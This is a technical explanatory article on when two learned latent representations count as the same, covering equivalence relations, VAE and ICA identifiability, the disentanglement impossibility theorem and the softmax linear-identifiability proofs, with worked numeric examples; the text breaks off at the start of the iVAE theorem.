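# Affine and permutation equivalence as the test of whether two learned latent representations are the same

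## What does it mean for two learned latent representations to be the same?

Many machine-learning models turn each input into a short vector of numbers, called its latent representation, which is meant to summarise what lies behind the input, such as the position or size of an object in an image. Training the same model again from a different random seed usually produces different numbers. Sometimes the difference is trivial, as when the second run stores the same quantities in another order. In other cases no simple conversion takes one set of numbers to the other. Telling these cases apart requires deciding which conversions count as trivial. Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, give what they describe as a standard definition for deep generative models, under which two representations are the same if an affine transform (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant shift) or,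 more strictly, a permutation of the coordinates turns one into the other. They add that these are often the forms of sameness that experiments test and that matter to practitioners.

The question hardly arises for some older methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, and it arrives at the same representation every time, even from a random starting guess. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are not guaranteed to do this. Willetts and Paige think this matters for anyone who wants to interpret the latents, since a representation that looks meaningful may only be the result of a particular random seed.

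### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model. The standard example of a neural network built around such variables is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

Take a collection of black-and-white images, 28 pixels by 28, each showing one white square of fixed size somewhere on a black background. Two numbers, the horizontal and the vertical position, account for everything that varies. A VAE with two latents, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, describes such images in two steps. It first draws $z$ from a fixed distribution called the prior. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard Gaussian as the canonical choice: independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network called the decoder then turns $z$ into 784 probabilities,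 one per pixel, and each pixel comes out white with its own probability. (Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use this same recipe as their simple example for binary data.) Averaging over every $z$ that the prior could have produced gives the distribution of the images themselves:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Given an image $x$, a second network, the encoder, outputs a mean and a spread for each latent, which together describe the values of $z$ that could plausibly have produced $x$. Researchers often use the vector of means, written $f(x)$, as the latent representation.

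Training adjusts both networks so as to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed images:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild $x$ from the encoder's $z$. The second, a measure of the gap between two distributions, keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. The true position of the square appears in neither term.

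If training goes perfectly, $p_\theta(x)$ matches the distribution of the data, but we know nothing else about the result. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) state in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that, without a further guarantee, the other distributions a VAE learns, including the one that links images to latents, are generally meaningless. One run may put the horizontal position in $z_1$, another in $z_2$, and a third may measure position along the two diagonals, while all three generate equally convincing squares.

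### Why the weights are the wrong thing to compare

Statisticians have a name for the missing guarantee. A model is identifiable if equal distributions imply equal parameters:

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta'$$

A Gaussian with unknown mean and unknown positive standard deviation meets this condition. If we write the mean as $a + b$, with $a$ and $b$ as separate parameters, the condition fails, because no amount of data can distinguish $a = 1, b = 2$ from $a = 0, b = 3$.

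The weights of a neural network fail it too, and far more thoroughly. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

$$y = a_1\,\varphi(w_1 x + b_1) + a_2\,\varphi(w_2 x + b_2)$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function. Swap the two neurons, so that each takes over the other's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. The list of weights has changed, but the sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the function is the same. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) sets out. Two hidden layers of ten neurons each already allow about 13 trillion rearrangements. If the activation is ReLU (which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero), one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weight and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number;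 *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out this case alongside the swap. That makes the set of equivalent weights infinite.

Most of this redundancy does not affect whether two representations are the same. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of the encoder, for example, leaves its output $f(x)$ unchanged. A model's latent representations can therefore be identifiable even when its parameters are not, as Willetts and Paige point out. Khemakhem and colleagues mark this distinction by using one symbol for the weights and another, $\theta$, for the functions those weights compute. The object to compare across runs is the representation function, which maps inputs to latent vectors.

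Two networks can produce the same output from different representations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), includes the case of a network with no activation function between two layers. If the first layer's output is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the second layer's weights by its inverse, the final output stays the same, but the vector between the layers changes. If that vector is the representation, requiring two runs to compute exactly the same $f$ is too strict. Even the order of the coordinates is arbitrary, since nothing about a white square makes horizontal position the first latent and vertical position the second.

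### Identifiability up to an equivalence

The remedy is to replace "equal" with "equivalent" and then to say precisely what "equivalent" means. An equivalence relation, written $\sim$, has three properties, which Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) list in an appendix to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*:

- everything is equivalent to itself (reflexivity);
- if $a \sim b$ then $b \sim a$ (symmetry);
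- if $a \sim b$ and $b \sim c$ then $a \sim c$ (transitivity).

Sameness should be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, but some natural definitions of it are not. "One can compute the second representation from the first" is not symmetric, since one can compute a representation that holds only the horizontal position from one that holds the horizontal and vertical positions, but not the reverse. "The two differ by less than 1%" is not transitive, because small differences can add up along a chain of runs. A relation with all three properties divides the possible representations into separate classes, so it makes sense to say that ten runs all landed in the same class. The properties are quick to check for relations defined by matrices. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020) does this for a permutation relation: the identity matrix gives reflexivity, inverses give symmetry and products give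 transitivity.

Khemakhem and colleagues then define a model as identifiable up to $\sim$ if

$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\tilde\theta}(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde\theta \sim \theta$$

How strict this definition is depends on the choice of $\sim$. If $\sim$ is equality, we recover the classical definition. If $\sim$ counts all representations as equivalent, every model satisfies the definition, which makes it useless. Useful choices lie in between, and three recur throughout the literature. In the table, $f$ and $f'$ are the representation functions of two runs, each with $n$ coordinates, and $\pi$ is a reordering of the numbers 1 to $n$. The examples suppose that the second run has learned $f'(x) = (h, v)$, the horizontal and vertical positions of the square.

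| Equivalence | Condition, for every input $x$ | A first run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $f_i(x) = a_i\, f'_{\pi(i)}(x) + c_i$, with every $a_i \neq 0$ | $(1 - 2v,\ 3h)$ |
| Affine | $f(x) = A f'(x) + c$, with $A$ an invertible matrix | $(h + v,\ h - v)$ |
| Coordinatewise | $f_i(x) = g_i\big(f'_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)$, with every $g_i$ invertible | $(v^3,\ h)$ |

Permutation equivalence is the strictest of the three and implies both of the others. It is the affine case in which $A$ has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, and the coordinatewise case in which every $g_i$ is a straight line. Neither affine nor coordinatewise equivalence implies the other. The pair $(h + v, h - v)$ is an affine transform of $(h, v)$ but not a coordinatewise one, because it mixes the coordinates. The pair $(v^3, h)$ is coordinatewise equivalent to $(h, v)$, but no affine map relates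 them because cubing is nonlinear. If the representations fill a region of the space and not just a curve or a few points, any two that are both affine and coordinatewise equivalent are also permutation equivalent. Dropping the constant $c$ from the affine condition gives linear equivalence, which is the same as affine equivalence when both representations have mean zero.

Affine equivalence allows two representations to differ in more ways than permutation equivalence does. With ten latents, an affine map has 110 adjustable numbers, while a permutation with its scales and offsets has 20, plus a choice of order. In practice, the choice of relation determines whether a single coordinate has a meaning that holds across runs. Under permutation equivalence, "latent 3 is the horizontal position" can carry over to another run, with a different index and perhaps different units. It can't under affine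 equivalence, because the other run may have spread horizontal position over all ten of its latents. The information as a whole still carries over, as do the straight lines and flat planes in the latent space.

Authors who use the word "permutation" usually allow more than reordering. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), permutation equivalence means, for Gaussian latents of fixed variance, that each coordinate of one representation is a scaled and shifted copy of a coordinate of the other. Gresele and colleagues allow reordering and rescaling when they discuss linear independent component analysis (ICA), a method that separates mixed signals into independent sources. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022), however, uses the word literally, to mean only reordering, when it calls identification up to permutations "the gold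 standard". The difference matters little in most applications, because the units, zero point and direction of a latent are conventions. The table's version allows all three to vary.

The terms "weak" and "strong" identifiability, which Willetts and Paige use for the affine and permutation cases respectively, can also mislead. Khemakhem and colleagues, who defined the terms, apply them to the prior's sufficient statistics rather than to the latents themselves. These statistics are fixed functions of each latent, such as $z$ and $z^2$, through which the prior's parameters enter its formula. As a result, their strong form typically recovers the latents up to a permutation *and* an invertible function of each coordinate, which is coordinatewise equivalence in the table's terms. No stronger result is possible for a model that assumes only that its latents are independent. As Gresele and colleagues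 point out, independent variables remain independent after each passes through a function of its own, so independence cannot show which version was the original.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

So far "the same" has meant that one run matches another, but people often want the representation to match the factors that produced the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that earlier work generally treated these two properties as one, and they define each separately. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the group of allowed transformations (all invertible linear maps, for instance), and consider the parameter settings that minimise the model's expected loss.

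- Statistical identifiability: for any two such settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives $\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon$.
- Structural identifiability: for any such setting $\theta$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives $\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon$, where $u(x)$ is the vector of true factors behind $x$.

The definitions include a tolerance $\epsilon$ because real models never agree exactly; setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the strict version. The definitions use a loss rather than a probability distribution, so they also cover models without a $p_\theta(x)$ to compare, such as ordinary autoencoders.

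Structural identifiability is the stronger property. For $\epsilon = 0$, the proof is that if $h \circ f_\theta = u$ and $h' \circ f_{\theta'} = u$, then $f_\theta = h^{-1} \circ h' \circ f_{\theta'}$, and $h^{-1} \circ h'$ is itself an allowed transformation. The converse fails, which Nelson and colleagues illustrate with a straight line fitted to data that do not lie on one. If the truth is $y = x^2$ plus noise, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, then given enough data, every least-squares fit returns the same wrong answer, the line $y = x - 1/6$.

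Whether a model has recovered the true latents depends on the chosen equivalence as much as on the model. Suppose two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with variance 1, are observed through two sensors, one recording $s_1 + s_2$ and the other $(s_1 - s_2)/2$. The sensor readings are uncorrelated and have variances 2 and 1/2, so every run of PCA returns those two readings, up to sign. Under permutation equivalence, the runs all match but none has recovered the factors, because each component has a correlation of about 0.71, in absolute value, with both $s_1$ and $s_2$. Under affine equivalence, every run has recovered them, because adding half the first reading to the second gives $s_1$ and subtracting the second from half the first gives $s_2$.

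If the process that generated the data belongs to the family of models under study, its parameters are one more setting that produces the right distribution, so identifiability up to $\sim$ makes every perfectly fitted model equivalent to the true process. Nelson and colleagues interpret the result of Khemakhem and colleagues this way, as a statistical guarantee that becomes structural under this extra assumption. The assumption can hold by construction for simulated data, but nobody can check it for photographs.

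Testing the two properties also requires different things. Measuring agreement with the truth requires data whose factors are known, so Khemakhem and colleagues ran their main comparison on artificial time series that they had generated themselves. Measuring agreement between runs only requires training the model again, which is possible with any dataset. Two runs can pass this second test without matching the truth, as the sensors show. The definitions assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a real failure may only mean that one run went badly. But it still shows that at least one of the runs has missed the true factors. Equivalence is symmetric and transitive, so if the true factors were equivalent to both runs, the runs would be equivalent to each other.

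## Why can two models fit the data equally well and still disagree about the latents?

The simplest way for two perfectly fitted models to disagree is for one to be a rotated copy of the other. Take a VAE with two latents and the standard Gaussian prior, whose density is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\Big)$$

The prior density depends only on the distance of $z$ from the origin, so rotating the plane about the origin leaves the prior unchanged.

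Let $g$ be the decoder of this model, and let $M$ be a rotation by 30 degrees:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.50 \\ 0.50 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

A second decoder, $g'(z) = g(M^{-1}z)$, rotates its input back by 30 degrees and then applies $g$. If the first model's code for some image is $(1, 2)$, the second model's is $M(1,2) = (-0.13,\ 2.23)$. Given that code, the second decoder recovers $(1, 2)$ and outputs the same pixel probabilities as the first. The prior density is about 0.013 at both codes, because both lie at distance $\sqrt 5$ from the origin. The same holds for every other point, so the two models generate every image with the same probability. Yet every code except the origin differs between them. On latent 1, the first model places this image one standard deviation above average, while the second places it slightly below average.

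The second model needs no extra layer, because the first layer of its decoder can absorb $M^{-1}$ into its weights. Khemakhem and colleagues use this argument to show that a VAE with a Gaussian prior is unidentifiable. The argument also holds for angles other than 30 degrees and for more than two latents. A rotation of $n$ latents has $n(n-1)/2$ free angles, so with ten latents there are 45.

The two models are affinely equivalent, since $M$ is invertible. They are not permutation equivalent, because latent 1 of the first model correlates with both latents of the second, at 0.87 with latent 1 and 0.50 with latent 2.

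### What linear ICA can and cannot recover

Statisticians met this problem decades before neural networks, in factor analysis, which models observed variables as linear combinations of Gaussian factors plus noise. They called it the indeterminacy of factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, present ICA as the solution. The linear ICA model is

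$$x = As = a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_n s_n$$

where the sources $s_i$ are independent and $a_i$ is column $i$ of an unknown invertible matrix $A$. In the usual illustration, three microphones record three people talking at once, and the task is to recover the three voices from the recordings alone. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defines ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. He describes it as an extension of PCA, which can only remove correlations.

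The formula does not determine the scale, sign or order of the voices. Doubling the first voice and halving $a_1$ leaves the recordings unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or listing the voices in another order. More data can't settle the choice, because the recordings themselves are identical in each case, not only their distribution. Researchers can settle it by convention. They usually give every source a variance of 1, which fixes the scale but leaves the sign open. This does not recover how loud each speaker really was. They could also agree on rules for sign and order.

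Rotation is different because the distribution of the sources determines whether the data can help. Suppose we first whiten the data with a linear map that makes the observed variables uncorrelated with variance 1. The remaining unknown matrix is then orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). For ten variables, $A$ has 100 entries and the covariance matrix supplies 55 distinct numbers, which leaves 45 unknowns, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions. If the sources are Gaussian, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so the data contain no further information about these angles. Other distributions do provide such information. For example, two independent uniform sources fill a square, so we can see whether it has been turned, whereas two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after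 any rotation.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for any number of sources, and in two dimensions it takes only a few lines. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent with variance 1 and smooth densities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose that rotating them by an angle $\theta$ gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ that are again independent. The log-density of $x$ is then a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing that derivative out in terms of the sources gives

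$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\big[(\log p_1)''(s_1) - (\log p_2)''(s_2)\big] = 0 \quad\text{for all } s_1, s_2$$

Either $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees or the bracket is always zero. In the first case, the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. In the second, both second derivatives must equal the same constant, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ can vary separately. Both log-densities are then quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian.

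Linear ICA is therefore identifiable up to permutation equivalence when at most one source is Gaussian. If several are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the non-Gaussian sources but leaves the Gaussian ones mixed with each other. The field usually credits the identifiability result to Comon, though Hyvärinen and colleagues note that Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s.

### Why independence is not enough in the nonlinear case

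Non-Gaussian latents can make a linear model identifiable, but they don't do the same for a VAE, whose decoder is nonlinear. This follows from a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results* (1999).

Consider the heights and weights of a large population, which are clearly correlated. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At any given height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so knowing someone's height does not help to predict the percentile. Height and percentile are independent, and together they still determine the person's weight. In symbols, the new variable is the conditional cumulative distribution function:

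$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

For a third variable, one takes its percentile among cases with the same values of the first two, and so on. Khemakhem and colleagues compare the procedure to Gram–Schmidt, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one vector at a time. Each new variable is uniformly distributed, and a one-variable function can then give it any other continuous distribution. The procedure can therefore turn any random vector with a density into the same number of independent standard Gaussian variables, whatever process produced the data.

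So a solution always exists, but it is far from unique. Starting with weight gives another pair: weight, and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. These are also independent and also determine both measurements, but in general no affine or coordinatewise map turns one pair into the other. Applying any invertible transformation to the data first can give yet another pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. For example, the brightness of the top-left pixel could count as one in a collection of greyscale photographs.

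Assuming that the true sources are non-Gaussian does not exclude these solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the constructed variables can have any individual distributions, including exactly those of the true sources. The argument assumes that the data points are drawn independently from one distribution, with no time order or similar structure to exploit.

### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

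Machine-learning researchers often want a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone cannot guarantee one. Their theorem concerns two or more latents with a density of the form $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, that is, independent latents. For any such prior, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ with two properties:

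- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$;
- almost everywhere, every partial derivative $\partial f_i / \partial z_j$ is non-zero, so a change in any one coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

Khemakhem and colleagues construct such maps by converting each latent to a standard Gaussian, applying the same rotation, and converting back. If the white square's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a square at $(0.50, 0.90)$ becomes $(0, 1.28)$ on the Gaussian scale. Rotating by 30 degrees gives $(-0.64, 1.11)$, and converting back gives $(0.26, 0.87)$. The new latents are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each partial derivative of the map is an entry of $M$ multiplied by positive factors from the conversions, so none is zero, because $M$ has no zero entries.

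No affine map relates the new latents to the old ones, because the conversions are curved. This can also happen when the latents are Gaussian. For example, each point in the plane can be rotated about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, at 30 degrees per unit. Each circle around the origin maps onto itself, so the Gaussian stays the same, but straight lines through the origin become spirals. With an unrestricted decoder, two models can therefore fit the data perfectly and still fail even the affine test.

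Suppose a method finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$. A second generative model, with latents $f(z)$ and a decoder that first undoes $f$, produces exactly the same images. The representation is thoroughly entangled with respect to this second model's latents, as *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. The method had only the images, which fit both models equally well, so it must be wrong about one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that unlimited data would not help.

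The theorem is about arbitrary generative models, so disentanglement may still be possible in practice, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes. *A Commentary* explains that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that a training method may favour some solutions over others. For example, rotating a VAE's latents leaves the likelihood unchanged, but training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. If the encoder can only output uncorrelated latents for each image, as in most VAEs, that bound can be tighter for some rotations than for others.

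Correlated priors are no way out, although the theorem covers only independent latents. Khemakhem and colleagues show this for a prior of any shape by combining the two arguments above. Let $h$ be the construction of Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which turns $z$ into independent standard Gaussians. Then

$$z' = h^{-1}\big(M\,h(z)\big)$$

has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and a flexible enough decoder can undo the change. The result holds for every unconditional prior, meaning one that is the same for every data point. The usual remedies are accordingly to restrict the decoder or to let the prior depend on an auxiliary variable, such as a class label.

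### A general account of the ambiguities

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, put all these cases into one framework. A model in their sense consists of a set of admissible decoders and a set of admissible priors. Suppose that two fits, with decoders $g_a$ and $g_b$ and priors $P_a$ and $P_b$, give the same data distribution. To convert a code from the first fit to the second, decode it with $g_a$ and then find the code from which $g_b$ gives the same output:

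$$T = g_b^{-1} \circ g_a$$

The two fits give the same data distribution exactly when $T$ carries $P_a$ to $P_b$. A transformation of the latents is therefore an ambiguity of the model if and only if it both maps one admissible prior to another (or to itself) and has the form $g_b^{-1} \circ g_a$ for two admissible decoders, so that a change of decoder can compensate for it. Further assumptions about decoders or priors can shrink the set of ambiguities but cannot enlarge it.

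| Model | Admissible decoders | Admissible priors | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Linear | Standard Gaussian only | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Linear | All independent, non-Gaussian | Order, scale and sign |
| VAE | Any invertible | Standard Gaussian only | All maps that preserve the Gaussian, including curved ones |
| Nonlinear ICA | Any invertible | All independent | All maps from one independent distribution to another |

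The framework also explains why, in the first two rows, ICA has an ambiguity of scale and factor analysis has none. Factor analysis fixes the variance of each latent at 1, so doubling a latent would give it a variance of 4, which the model does not allow. ICA learns the distributions of its sources along with $A$, so a rescaled source is as valid as the original. Fixing those distributions in advance would remove most of the remaining ambiguity. For example, if source 1 must follow a fixed uniform distribution centered on zero and source 2 a particular asymmetric one, the two sources cannot be swapped or rescaled. Only the sign of source 1 remains ambiguous, because its distribution is symmetric.

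How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on how the latents are used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy imagine two laboratories with different but equivalent fits of the same model. Suppose both encode an image, add the same amount to latent 3 and decode the result. They are guaranteed to get the same new image, whatever the image, latent and amount, only if the map $T$ between their latents is a pure shift. If they instead test whether latent 3 is independent of some observed variable, they will agree even when $T$ applies a different invertible function to each coordinate.

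### Removing all ambiguity

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if the only remaining transformation is the identity. This is stricter than the permutation sense of the term because it also fixes the order, sign and scale of the latents. They prove that two kinds of model are strongly identifiable.

One kind of model leaves the decoder unrestricted but fixes a separate prior for each value of a known label. The priors must belong to one exponential family, with densities of the form $m(z)\exp(\eta^\top t(z) - a(\eta))$, where $m$ is positive everywhere and the statistics $t(z)$ determine $z$. If $t$ has $K$ components, the model needs $K + 1$ label values whose parameter vectors $\eta$ span all $K$ dimensions.

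For example, suppose three labels give the latents Gaussian priors $N(\mu, I)$ with means $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An ambiguity has to preserve all three distributions, so it also has to preserve the ratios of their densities. The ratio of the second to the first is $e^{z_1 - 1/2}$, which determines $z_1$. The ratio of the third to the first determines $z_2$ in the same way, so the ambiguity must leave every point where it is. With only the first two labels, $z_1$ would be fixed but $z_2$ could still change.

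A model can learn its priors from data, as long as they are frozen at some point in training. But two runs that each learned and froze their own priors would be two different models, so the guarantee would not cover a comparison between them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy recommend publishing the frozen values with the results.

The other kind needs no labels and only one fixed prior, with a density that is positive everywhere, but it restricts the decoder to triangular increasing maps, with as many latents as observed variables. The first observed variable is an increasing function of $z_1$ alone, the second depends on $z_1$ and $z_2$ and increases with $z_2$, and so on. Inverting or composing such maps gives another map of the same kind, so $T$ is triangular and increasing too. Only one triangular increasing map carries a given distribution to another. Both $T$ and the identity carry the prior to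 itself, so $T$ must be the identity. If the model learns the distributions of its independent latents instead of fixing them, the latents are determined only up to an invertible function of each coordinate. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also prove a version in which every $T$ must be an optimal transport map (one that moves a distribution onto another at the lowest total cost), but they know of no flexible family of decoders that meets this condition.

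These proofs assume that the data is unlimited, that no decoder maps two different codes to the same output, and that all the decoders have the same range. They also largely exclude discrete data, such as black-and-white pixels.

Even where the assumptions hold, strong identifiability guarantees only that runs agree. A triangular decoder trained on heights and weights, in that order, will always learn the same two latents, which are those given by Darmois's construction. Latent 1 is height on a different scale, and latent 2 is the percentile of weight among people of the same height, also on a different scale. If the columns of the dataset had been in the other order, every run would have agreed on weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight, again on different scales.

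## Why is an affine map the usual allowance?

An affine map is the usual allowance because of proofs about several widely used kinds of model. These proofs show that if two models of such a kind produce equal distributions, their representations, or certain functions of them, must be affinely related. Under other assumptions, the ambiguity can be larger or smaller. With an unrestricted decoder, two models can fit the data perfectly and still differ by a curved map, while strict enough assumptions leave no ambiguity at all. The proofs don't cover neural networks in general, so a model outside these families may well fail the affine test even when every run has trained perfectly.

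### Softmax models

The shortest proof concerns models that predict a label $y$ from an input $x$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(w_y^\top f(x)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(w_{y'}^\top f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation, with $n$ coordinates, and $w_y$ is a vector that the model learns for label $y$. In an image classifier, $f$ is the whole network up to the final layer, and the vectors $w_y$ are the columns of that layer's weight matrix. In a language model such as GPT-2, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token (a word or part of one), and the vectors $w_y$ come from a lookup table.

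Suppose that two runs give the same probabilities for every input. They then also agree on the ratio between the probabilities of any two labels $a$ and $b$. The denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(w_a - w_b)^\top f(x) = (w'_a - w'_b)^\top f'(x)$$

This is one linear equation in the $n$ coordinates of $f(x)$. Choosing $n$ pairs of labels gives $n$ equations. If the columns of $L$ are the first run's difference vectors and those of $L'$ the second run's, then

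$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

Since $L$ and $L'$ contain only label vectors, $A$ is the same for every input. However nonlinear the two networks are, their representations differ only by this fixed $n \times n$ matrix.

The proof requires $L$ to be invertible, and $A$ is invertible only if $L'$ is too. There must therefore be $n$ pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both runs, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. That takes at least $n + 1$ labels.

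A two-dimensional representation therefore needs three. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and two runs learn these label vectors:

| Label | First run, $w$ | Second run, $w'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Dog | $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Horse | $(0, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |

Subtracting the cat vector from the other two gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the first run, and $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in the second. The two equations are

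$$f_1 = 2f'_1 + f'_2, \qquad f_2 = f'_1 + f'_2$$

If both runs give a photograph the probabilities 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the log-ratio of dog to cat is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ and that of horse to cat is 0. The first run therefore represents the photograph as $(2.08, 0)$, and the second as $(2.08, -2.08)$, which satisfies both equations. The runs are linearly equivalent but not permutation equivalent, because each coordinate of the first combines both coordinates of the second.

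Without the horses, only the first equation remains. The first run's predictions then don't depend on $f_2$, so $f_2$ could be anything, such as the photograph's brightness. The same happens with three labels if their vectors lie on one line, such as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$.

Roeder and colleagues consider such an alignment unlikely, since random initial weights and gradual updates would produce an exact one with probability zero. But the vectors could still nearly line up. The inverse of $L^\top$ would then have very large entries, and tiny differences in the predicted probabilities could become large differences in the representation. Having too few labels is a more obvious problem. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its representation has at most nine coordinates, whereas a language model usually has far more tokens than coordinates.

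Many classifiers also add a bias to each label's score. The log-ratios then contain an extra constant, and the same steps give $f(x) = Af'(x) + c$, an affine relation.

### Where the offset comes from

An offset can also appear without any biases. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, study conditional energy-based models, which reverse the direction of prediction. Instead of the probability of a label given an image, they describe the distribution of images given a label or some other conditioning variable $y$:

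$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{\exp\big(-w(y)^\top f(x)\big)}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \int \exp\big(-w(y)^\top f(x)\big)\,dx$$

One network computes $f(x)$ and another computes $w(y)$. Their inner product is the energy, and inputs with low energy are more probable.

In a softmax model the denominator is a sum over labels. It depends only on $x$, so it cancels when we compare two labels for the same input. Here $Z(y)$ is an integral over inputs and depends on $y$, so it does not cancel. Comparing a value $y^l$ with a reference value $y^0$ gives

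$$\big(w(y^l) - w(y^0)\big)^\top f(x) + \log\frac{Z(y^l)}{Z(y^0)} = \big(w'(y^l) - w'(y^0)\big)^\top f'(x) + \log\frac{Z'(y^l)}{Z'(y^0)}$$

Stacking $n$ such equations and solving for $f(x)$ as before gives $f(x) = Af'(x) + c$. The normalising constants do not depend on $x$, so together they form the fixed vector $c$.

Adding a constant vector $c$ to $f(x)$ multiplies the numerator by $\exp(-w(y)^\top c)$ for every input. $Z(y)$ changes by the same factor, so the density stays the same. In a softmax model without biases, the same shift would add $w_y^\top c$ to the score of label $y$. This amount generally differs between labels, so the predictions would change.

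The label vectors of a softmax model do have this freedom. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every label's score by the same amount for a given input, so the probabilities stay the same. Roeder and colleagues state that the label vectors of two runs are also linearly related, but in general the relation is only affine. In the example above, no linear map takes the first run's cat vector, $(0,0)$, to the second run's, $(1,0)$.

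The *ICE-BeeM* theorem requires $n + 1$ values of $y$ for which the differences $w(y^l) - w(y^0)$ are linearly independent, as in the diversity condition. It also requires the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ to have full rank, which makes $A$ invertible as long as the representation has no more coordinates than the input. The theorem also covers larger representations, but with a weaker guarantee. For example, with five coordinates computed from three input variables, the rank of $A$ might be only 3. The relation may then fail to be symmetric, which an equivalence relation must be. Khemakhem and colleagues restore symmetry by requiring one matrix for each direction. They also show that $A$ is still invertible if some $n + 1$ inputs have representations whose differences are linearly independent.

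They call the affine relation weak identifiability and apply the term to the representation itself. In their view, it may be enough when the representation feeds a classifier, because an affine map keeps flat boundaries between classes flat. It is not enough for a causal discovery method they cite, which tests whether individual latents are independent of the observed variables. Those tests give the right answer only for the true latents, which a rotation would mix.

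### The iVAE theorem

In both of these models, the representation enters the log-probability through an inner product, so comparing labels gives linear equations for it. An ordinary VAE has no such inner product. Khemakhem and colleagues put one into the prior, in a model they call the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Its prior depends on an auxiliary variable $u$, such as a class label or the time at which someone recorded the data. Given $u$, the latents are independent and each follows an exponential-family distribution:

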